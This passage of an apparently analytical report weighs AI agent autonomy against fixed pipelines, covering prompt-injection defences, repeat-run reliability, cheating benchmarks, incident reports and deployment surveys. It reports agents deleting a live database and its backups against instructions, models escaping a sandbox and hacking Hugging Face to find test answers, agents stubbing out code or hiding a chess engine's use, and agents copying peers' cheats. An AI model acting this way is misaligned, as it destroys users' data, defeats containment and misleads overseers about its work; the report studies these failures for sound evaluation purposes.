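| None | 16 | 23 |
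| Fast classifier | 4 | 13 |
| Written judgement | 2 | 22 |

Suppose one case in 1,000 contains an attack, and a person finishes each task that a guard blocks, at $8 per task. The fast classifier then adds $2.50 of manual work per case, so it pays for itself only if a successful attack does more than about $13,300 of damage. The written judgement adds 25 cents of manual work per case and breaks even at about $1,100 of damage, not counting the cost of running it.

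This is a vendor's test of its own four-billion-parameter model, and 32 tasks are too few for precise estimates. A third guard, which matched fixed text patterns, blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the user's tasks in the attacked runs, down from 42 without a guard. The company's largest model completed 28 of the 32 legitimate tasks with no guard and resisted all 64 attacks, though it ran with different settings. A better model may therefore be a better choice than adding a guard to a weak one.

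### Counting the approvals an agent still needs

Companies often protect an agent by having a person approve every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that researchers should credit a defence for the approvals it makes unnecessary. They define autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take safely without human approval. This measure differs from the share of the control flow that the model decides, since the model chooses the steps in all the agents they tested.

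Their defence uses software to label each item of data as trusted or untrusted and to record who may read it. Anything the model derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. A consequential action needs a person's approval unless the model chose it while working from trusted data, or the action sends information that every recipient is allowed to read.

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo:

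- Basic asks a person to approve every consequential action.
- Basic-IFC is the same agent with labels, and asks only when an action breaks the rules. IFC stands for information-flow control.
- FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. The agent may open a variable, but everything it does afterwards then counts as untrusted.
- Prudentia, the new design, tells the model the rules and makes it justify opening a variable. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document.

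Vouching saves time when a document leads to many actions. If an email lists ten jobs, a person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, but one careless approval would then allow all ten.

The researchers counted the approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed. They also measured the share of tasks it completed with no approvals, with at most one, and so on. The table gives averages over five runs.

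| Model | Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | Basic-IFC | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | Basic-IFC | 72.2% | 39.4 | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
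| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without any approvals as Basic did with a person approving every consequential action. Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks, while Basic needed about three for every four. Prudentia also completed the most tasks without approval with o3-mini and o4-mini, about 59% with each model. But with GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES, and both completed fewer tasks overall than Basic. Prudentia's extra planning seems to require a model that reasons well.

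The loss of up to 30% in earlier studies comes from comparing a defended agent that never asks for help with an undefended agent that may do anything. On that comparison, FIDES with GPT-5 completes 57.1% of tasks, 15 points fewer than the 72.3% completed by Basic, the undefended agent. If both agents must be safe and neither may ask a person, Basic completes only 35.1%, 22 points fewer than FIDES.

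Kolluri and colleagues also ran 84 attack cases from WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Across four models, attacks diverted Basic in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as Basic. But the users' only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the agent to read untrusted text before deciding what to do, so Prudentia could hide all such text without hindering the agent.

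With GPT-4o, Prudentia uses about three to five cents more in tokens per task than Basic-IFC. An approval that takes 30 seconds costs 50 cents in labor at $60 an hour, so Prudentia covers its extra token cost if it removes at least one approval in every ten tasks.

No people took part in the experiments. The researchers assumed that reviewers would approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones, and that every label was correct. Labels also protect only against attacks, so a company may still want a person to check for misunderstandings, which can do damage too.

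### Can any policy block every attack?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true but not if an attacker made it up. Even after running every check available to it, the agent sees the same evidence in both cases.

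Because the agent has identical information in both situations, it must pay with the same probability, p, in each. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate refund with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to one, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A rule that always pays or always refuses is certain to be wrong in one of the two situations.

Such claims were hard to detect in some of their experiments. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the user had authorised a reply. Two injection detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors received only the email, which can't show what the user authorised.

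The theorem is conditional, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. It proves what happens if two situations are indistinguishable, not that every system faces such a pair. A reliable check that separates the situations removes the problem, and a designer can often add one for a narrow task. For example, an accounts department can pay only into bank accounts that it has already confirmed through a separate channel. A false account number on an invoice is then distinguishable from a true one, so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair of situations.

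Some ambiguous cases will remain, such as a supplier that really has changed banks. The theorem treats each one the system stops as a blocked legitimate action, but in an office the case goes to a clerk to check. If 1% of 10,000 monthly invoices have new bank details and each takes $8 to check, the checks cost $800 a month. For a narrow task, whether the trade-off matters may depend on how common such cases are, which the theorem does not estimate.

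The argument also applies to a clerk or a fixed pipeline, which would face the same choice given the same information. Autonomy makes the problem larger because an agent that can search, send email and pay makes more decisions that a false claim can influence.

The 96.7% result is also less worrying for narrow tasks than it seems. The user in those scenarios had not asked the assistant to send anything, so a plan written from the request alone would have had no step for sending email. It would have stopped every one of those attacks without losing any useful work. The problem is harder when a user asks an agent to handle the inbox and reply wherever a quick answer is needed. Some legitimate replies then depend on claims the agent can't check, and a plan that forbids those replies leaves part of the job undone.

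## Errors without an attacker: repeated runs and incident reports

An agent can fail even when nobody is attacking it. It may handle an invoice correctly on Monday and get the same one wrong on Tuesday, or complete a task in a way its owner would have forbidden. Average accuracy in a short test reveals little about either problem. Incident reports describe some of the worst results, but they don't show how often agents cause them.

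### Success on every run

Repeat-run reliability, written pass^k, is the chance that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, which tests agents on conversations with simulated customers. Many customers make the same request, so a shop needs an agent that gets it right every time.

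To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times, count the c successes and calculate C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. For the same six runs, pass@4 is 100%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and half the time on the rest. Its average is still 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on about 80% of tasks, rather than the 43% expected if attempts were independent. If an office can recognise the hard tasks, it can send them to a clerk. If the failures are scattered at random, it can't predict them, though a second attempt may succeed.

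An agent may also interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way every time. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five runs. Repeating the original test would not have shown how much Astra's behavior depended on the wording.

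Agents that read one another's work can also copy one another's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. A company that lets agents consult notes from earlier cases may therefore need to delete bad examples rather than just mark them as wrong.

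In the net-gain formula, a month's expected value depends on average accuracy, not on repeat-run reliability. Repeat-run reliability matters more when one failure spoils a whole batch, such as a payroll run. It also affects how far a company can trust a trial, since an agent may do much better in one round than in another, as the clinic's agent did.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, measured how reliably 18 models answer the same question across six runs in *Humanity's First Exam*. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

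The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 times in total. The table gives results, in per cent, for five of the 18 models. The second column is our calculation of what four tries would give if the tries were independent and every question were equally hard.

| Model | One try | Four tries, if independent | Four tries, measured | Four tries at each of four versions |
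|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 83.5 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 76.1 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 69.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 22.3 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

When the same question was repeated, the models' results were much more consistent than they would have been if the runs were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, nearly always failed on the same few questions. But failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four versions had been independent, it would have scored 77.4% on whole families of four, close to its actual 80.5%.

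An office rarely processes the same invoice twice, but it processes many similar ones, so its agent could pass every repeat of a test invoice and still fail on one that differs in a small detail. A second model may not catch the error either. In 83 of the 122 families on which at least two models failed, one version accounted for at least half of the failed tries.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort added only 3.1 percentage points on vision questions, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and rule-following questions, measured over all 16 tries. Longer reasoning might therefore do little for an agent that misreads scans.

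These failure rates are higher than a company should expect on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly in an earlier check. People also made mistakes. On average, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had removed any question that fewer than three of four people got right.

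The scores also count every failure equally. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of tries, which lowered its 16-try score from 67.4% to 63.0%. In the worked example, a refusal would cost $8 because the case would go to a person, while a wrong answer would cost $52.

Humanity's First Exam tested models that answered questions in a single reply without tools, rather than agents. An agent might count objects more accurately by writing code to enlarge the picture, but it could also make mistakes at more steps. There is less evidence from repeated agent runs. Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that coding agents' results also vary from run to run, but the problems they used were far harder than most office work.

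### Reaching the target the wrong way

An agent is reward hacking, or cheating, when it satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly. Gray Swan, an AI-security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) found that the rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 20 models. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

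A model's accuracy poorly predicts how often it cheats. The table lists the cheating rates beside single-try scores on Humanity's First Exam.

| Model | Correct on one try | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 4.1% |
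| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Opus 5.5 are about equally accurate, but Hydrogen cheated more than four times as often. Smaller differences may be due to chance, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The scenarios have to give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't apply directly to a company's own tasks.

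An agent has more ways than a script to meet a target without doing the work properly, because it can combine its tools in any order. Suppose the target is no unmatched invoices by the end of the day. A fixed pipeline either matches an invoice by its written rule or leaves it in the queue. An agent that can edit records might match it properly, mark it as a duplicate, attach it to the wrong contract or create a purchase order that never existed. All four actions clear the invoice from the queue, so a check that only counts unmatched invoices would accept any of them. With ten tools, there are 100 sequences of two actions and 100,000 of five, too many for the designer to inspect in advance.

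A script can also meet a target in the wrong way, but only if its author wrote that behavior into it, perhaps by accident. A model writing the script may take a shortcut, as in Kumar and colleagues' scheduling tasks, but a person can read the script before it handles a real case.

Cheating is expensive partly because a trial may count it as success. If one case in 100 looks correct but isn't, and each such case costs $52 as in the worked example, the agent is worth 52 cents less per case than the trial suggests. That is about equal to the example's expected loss from attacks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

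### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the agent was Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, add that the agent was supposed to work in a test environment, where it hit a credentials problem.

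The agent decided to delete something to fix that problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions reportedly prohibited destructive actions without explicit permission. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it should have asked first or found a safer solution. A model's later account of its own decision is weak evidence of what caused the decision, but the deletion was clearly the agent's choice.

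The agent's bad decision caused an outage because its permissions let it delete data on the live system while it was doing test work. The written prohibition did not block the command, which also deleted the backups. If the agent had been able to change only the test environment, the same decision would have done far less damage.

Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Mallett writes that the company recovered its data two days later, but also quotes Crane saying that three months of reservations were gone. Halamish and Tokarev report that the recovery relied partly on a three-month-old backup and that some recent data was lost permanently. Mallett also wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor, when it only supplied the model.

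The worked example has no separate term for an accident of this size. If an agent had a one-in-a-million chance per case of deleting data worth $500,000, the expected loss would be 50 cents a case, the same amount the example allows for attacks. The company could reduce this expected loss by narrowing the agent's permissions or keeping separate backups, without making the agent less autonomous.

### A Swedish television season

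In October 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, in which unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server.

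Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, disputed this after the story appeared. She said that no AI agent had acted independently and attributed the loss to human error. Landymore points out that her statement does not rule out AI involvement. For example, someone might have told an agent to delete the wrong folder. The agent's freedom to choose its steps would then have had little to do with the loss.

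The backup's role is clearer. Lindqvist said it had not worked, so the production team had to re-edit the season from the raw footage, which survived. The broadcaster postponed the premiere to the following year. A working backup would have prevented most of the harm whether a person, a script or an agent deleted the files, so this incident is poor evidence about the risks of autonomy.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

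In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that the models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

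The models looked for the answers instead of solving the test as intended. They reached the internet without permission by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Soon afterwards, Moonshot's Kimi K3 left its own test environment through an internet connection that its testers had unintentionally left open.

PocketOS gave its agent too much access, while OpenAI's agents found a way through their containment. Autonomy and permissions are harder to separate for a very capable agent, because it may have more access in practice than its owner intended. But OpenAI's agents were working on hacking exercises, and an agent that processes invoices has less reason to probe for security flaws.

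### Cyera's collection

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data-security products. They gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, used a Claude model to sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

Halamish and Tokarev class 137 cases in the collection as real-world damage. Of these, 65 involved deleted data or code, 30 a disrupted service, 23 silent corruption of records and 19 financial loss. Coding agents caused most of the deletions. In another case, a user asked an agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, but it also moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency into another account.

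The totals warrant caution. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some entries also provide little evidence about the effects of letting agents choose their own steps. The Sears Home Services case, for example, involved customer records in a publicly accessible database, and a fixed pipeline connected to that database would have had the same weakness. Three other entries each describe a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so the collection may include the same incident more than once.

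Cyera also has a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts that accompanied the company's launch of a product called Agent Guardian. The incidents may still be real, but this interest is a reason to check individual cases before relying on the total.

### Why incident lists give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and incident lists contain neither total. Nobody has counted the runs across all companies. If companies had run agents a million times during the period Cyera covered, 188 failures would be one in about 5,300 runs, but if they had run them a billion times, it would be one in about 5.3 million.

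The count of failures is also incomplete. Halamish and Tokarev think companies often don't disclose data leaks and excessive permissions, or never notice them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list drawn partly from tests of AI models, leaves out some of the cheating its compilers found. A deleted database is hard to hide, but an agent's $200 payment to the wrong supplier may never appear on a list, even if such mistakes cost companies more in total.

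Other lists have the opposite problem and include many trivial or doubtful cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user reports, which its compilers describe as unverified. A language model classified 40.7% of them as causing negligible harm and 3.4% as severe. These are shares of complaints that people chose to post, not of agent runs.

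Trends are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to companies adopting coding agents. This wider use could have increased the number of incidents even if each run had become safer, and press interest in such stories probably grew as well.

### When scripts go wrong

These lists cover AI systems, so they can't show whether agents fail more often than scripts. Ordinary software also deletes files and pays the wrong amount, but the news is less likely to report it.

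A script's errors tend to come in batches because it applies the same rule to every case. Suppose the pipeline in the worked example starts deducting an early-payment discount from invoices that don't qualify. If this affects 5% of its 7,000 monthly cases and nobody notices for three months, it makes 1,050 wrong payments, which cost $42,000 at $40 each. Over the same period, the agent's normal error rate of 4% on 9,500 monthly cases would produce 1,140 mistakes and cost $45,600, so one bad rule can do nearly as much damage as three months of the agent's errors.

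A script's mistakes are usually easier to clean up than an agent's. Once someone finds the faulty rule, a single database search can list every invoice it affected, and correcting the rule stops the problem, as it did for the clinic's script. The agent's 1,140 mistakes may have many different causes, and a clerk may have to find them one at a time.

But agents can make batch errors too. Copies of an agent usually run on the same model and instructions, so an ambiguous sentence in those instructions could affect thousands of cases, much as the chess instruction affected all 20 of Hoang's runs. An agent can also combine the two kinds of error by following a mistaken rule in most cases but not all, which would make the affected records harder to find than those a script got wrong.

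## Surveys and company reports from deployed systems

Surveys and company reports mostly describe systems that work well enough for their owners to keep them, and they cover a wider range than incident lists, which record agents that went wrong. They show fairly well how much autonomy organisations allow, how long agents run and what some of them cost. They are much weaker evidence on the net gain from autonomy, because they rarely compare an agent with a fixed pipeline doing the same work.

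### Measuring Agents in Production

From April to November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agent systems and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems for *Measuring Agents in Production*. The study covers 26 fields, including insurance, human resources and computer system maintenance.

Sixteen of the 20 teams had built a set workflow. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each job, but it can't reorder them or add another. Only one of the 20 systems explored freely, and it did so in a sandbox, with strict automated checks on its work.

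Pan and colleagues call all these systems agents, but most are LLM workflows under this report's definitions, some with a small agent working inside a step. So their success is partly evidence that fixed control flow works.

In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 practitioners answered this question, so sampling error alone could make the 68% off by about 12 points.

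The interviewed teams also restricted permissions. One agent that investigates outages can read the live system but not change it, and writes bug reports for engineers to act on. Other teams run rule-based checks on an agent's changes in a sandbox before the changes reach the live system. Of the surveyed systems, 52% serve the company's own employees, so an expert can often catch a mistake at once. A low accident rate in such systems would come as much from these restrictions as from the agents' good decisions. The restrictions do less to protect privacy, since 69% of the systems retrieve confidential data.

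### The preference for agents

Only 39% of practitioners had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. The alternatives included people doing the work by hand, so the share who had compared their agent with other software may be well below 39%. A clean comparison is often difficult. For example, one human resources agent replaced a mix of clerical work and older programs, and nobody could easily test the programs alone.

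Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents. This does not necessarily reflect a preference for autonomy, because an LLM workflow that beat an old script or a manual process would also count as a win for agents. The figure is also based on preferences rather than measurements. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of test cases with known answers, and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests.

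The 83% is even harder to interpret because the survey covers only deployed agents. If 100 companies tried both an agent and a script, and 60 went back to the script, the survey could reach only the other 40. Nearly all of those would prefer agents, even though most of the companies that tried both did not. People who volunteer for such a study may also be prouder of their systems than people who don't.

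The data are also old for this field, because models have improved a great deal since the last responses came in November 2025. A survey from late 2026 might find longer runs and fewer fixed workflows, particularly in programming.

### Why agents stopped after a few steps

The runs may have been short because the models were unreliable. Errors compound over a long run, so it makes sense to have a person check early. Practitioners named reliability as their main difficulty, and the interviewed teams said they limited steps because problems were complex, planning was unpredictable and responses were slow.

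Another possible explanation is that reviewers can check only a limited number of steps. If each step takes 15 seconds to check, reviewing 100 cases takes about four hours at ten steps per case and about 42 hours at 100 steps per case, however good the model is.

If unreliability keeps agent runs short, better models should lead to longer runs without any other change. But if the need for review limits them, runs would stay short until checking took less effort, for example because software tests did part of it.

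In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

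This growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that each new model should have brought a sharp jump if capability alone determined autonomy. It concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. This is consistent with autonomy being limited by review, or by users' habits and trust. But Anthropic sells the product, and it acknowledges that the figures also reflect changes in its users, their tasks and the software. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

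Other figures from the study fit the reliability explanation better. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, the staff were probably also learning to use the agent, and a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

Review seems to become harder as tasks grow. Anthropic also analysed tool calls by customers who use its models in their own software. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every action becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The hardest tasks may also come from experienced users, who leave the agent alone more often.

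Some pauses have little to do with either interpretation. When Claude Code paused on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also paused to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for missing passwords or access (12%). A more reliable model would still need some of these answers, because only the user has them. Requests for approval of an action accounted for 11% of the pauses.

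We can't tell from the evidence how much each cause contributed. Reliability was probably a real constraint in 2025, since the people who set the limits gave it as a reason. As models improve, the remaining limits will probably be due more to the difficulty of checking agents' work, especially where there is no equivalent of a software test. The insurance team in Pan and colleagues' study, for instance, learned of some mistakes only through later financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

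### How oversight changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users have shifted from approving actions to interrupting them. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent in a field with good tests. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, which suggests that many were paying attention. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

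Individual users may change less than the trend suggests. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group. New users also start with a setting that requires approval for every action, so part of the change may just be people adjusting their settings.

Anthropic's wider sample of almost a million tool calls suggests that most actions are low-risk. About 80% came from systems with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a single case often takes many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about one 20-call run in seven would include at least one. They are more likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as sending email to customers, so the average may understate the risk for a company whose agent does those jobs.

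A Claude model classified the calls and tended to record human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Because nearly half the calls were for software engineering, the sample does not represent accounts departments well.

Later figures from OpenAI suggest that users have kept giving agents more to do. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week, and someone running that many can hardly check every step.

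These figures describe what users asked for, not whether the agents succeeded. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how coding agents affect the work of the company's own researchers and includes success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

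A researcher who delegates a task still has to explain it and check the result. If a failed attempt is worthless, delegation saves time only when the explaining and checking take less than the success rate multiplied by the time the task would take a person. The last two columns of the table give this limit, using three and six hours as typical task lengths.

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October | Time limit, March | Time limit, October |
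|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

A researcher who spends an hour briefing the agent and checking its work would therefore have lost time on either kind of task in March and saved time on both in October. This estimate leaves out the model's cost and the value of tasks that the agent finishes with some help. The second omission matters because, according to The Rundown AI, people had intervened in more than half the successful tasks of four to eight hours in OpenAI's September data.

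OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise in the success rate doesn't measure how much the agents improved. Suppose that in March the agents succeeded 40% of the time on half the tasks and 6% of the time on the other half, which were of a different kind, for an average of 23%. If researchers stopped delegating the second kind, the rate would rise to 40% with the same agents.

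Success also varied greatly by task. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A company that knew only the average would delegate too little monitoring and too much of this coding.

Monitoring is also the easiest task to imagine a fixed pipeline doing. A script can watch a training run's error and memory use and alert an engineer when either crosses a threshold. An agent might notice problems that no threshold covers, or work out their cause, but the published figures don't show how many of its successes such alerts would have matched. The agents usually failed on serving code, for which there is no such obvious substitute.

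### What the research agents cost

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates even faster recent growth. The totals depend on which models people choose as well as how much work they delegate, and OpenAI's cost of running its models may be well below the list price.

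Whether $2,400 is too much depends on what the researchers would do without it. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For a team of ten to break even on that trade, six people with agents would have to do as much as ten without them, so each person's agents would have to add two-thirds of a researcher's work.

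At $2,400 a day, that is a bargain if a researcher costs more than $3,600 a day, or about $830,000 over 230 working days. Few companies have many employees that expensive. The same agents could therefore be worth the money at a leading AI laboratory and far too expensive in an ordinary office, even if they did both jobs equally well. However, the survey question was hypothetical, and respondents did not actually have to give up any colleagues.

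The measures of activity are even weaker evidence. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, but this total would include any time spent on useless ideas. Researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. The Rundown AI also describes an outside assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This assessment comes closer to measuring results, but it was not a controlled experiment, and it compared current progress with earlier progress rather than with fixed automation.

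### Rewriting Bun and the Copilot runtime

Two software projects from 2026 give a more concrete picture because each had a clear end point. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator had it translated from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent memory errors. GitHub translated the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. The figures come from Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*; InfoQ (2026), *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*; and GitHub's own account, Toub (2026), *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*.

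| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Staff | One engineer | Mainly one developer, with human review |
| AI cost | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Approach | All at once | In pieces, through 128 sets of changes |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

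The 64 agents that rewrote Bun in 11 days worked within structured workflows. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The loop then moved to the next file or error. The agents made many decisions within each job, but they didn't choose the order of the jobs. The design resembles the insurance workflow in Pan and colleagues' study more than the free 24-hour session that did well in machine learning competitions.

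Sumner changed the procedure whenever the agents went wrong. At first they disrupted one another's work by setting aside or resetting shared files, so he restricted the commands they could use. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins instead of fixing them. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. An engineer who knew the code less well might have noticed the stand-ins much later.

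Bun's tests were at least as important. They made more than a million checks on each main platform, and the same tests could run on both the old and new versions because they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that repeating this would require a robust set of tests, an engineer who knows the code well and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens.

Even these tests missed some mistakes. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it, all since fixed. In one case, a debugging check also added a file to a list that Bun needed later. The code looked almost identical in the two languages, but Rust leaves such checks out of released software, so the file was never added and a feature for updating web pages during development broke.

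The 11 days also cover only the work up to 14 May, when the team merged the new code into the main version. The team then went through 11 rounds of security review and made further repairs, and by early July the new version had not yet had a general release. But Claude Code had already been using it since June, and Willison found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code.

### How much the rewrites saved

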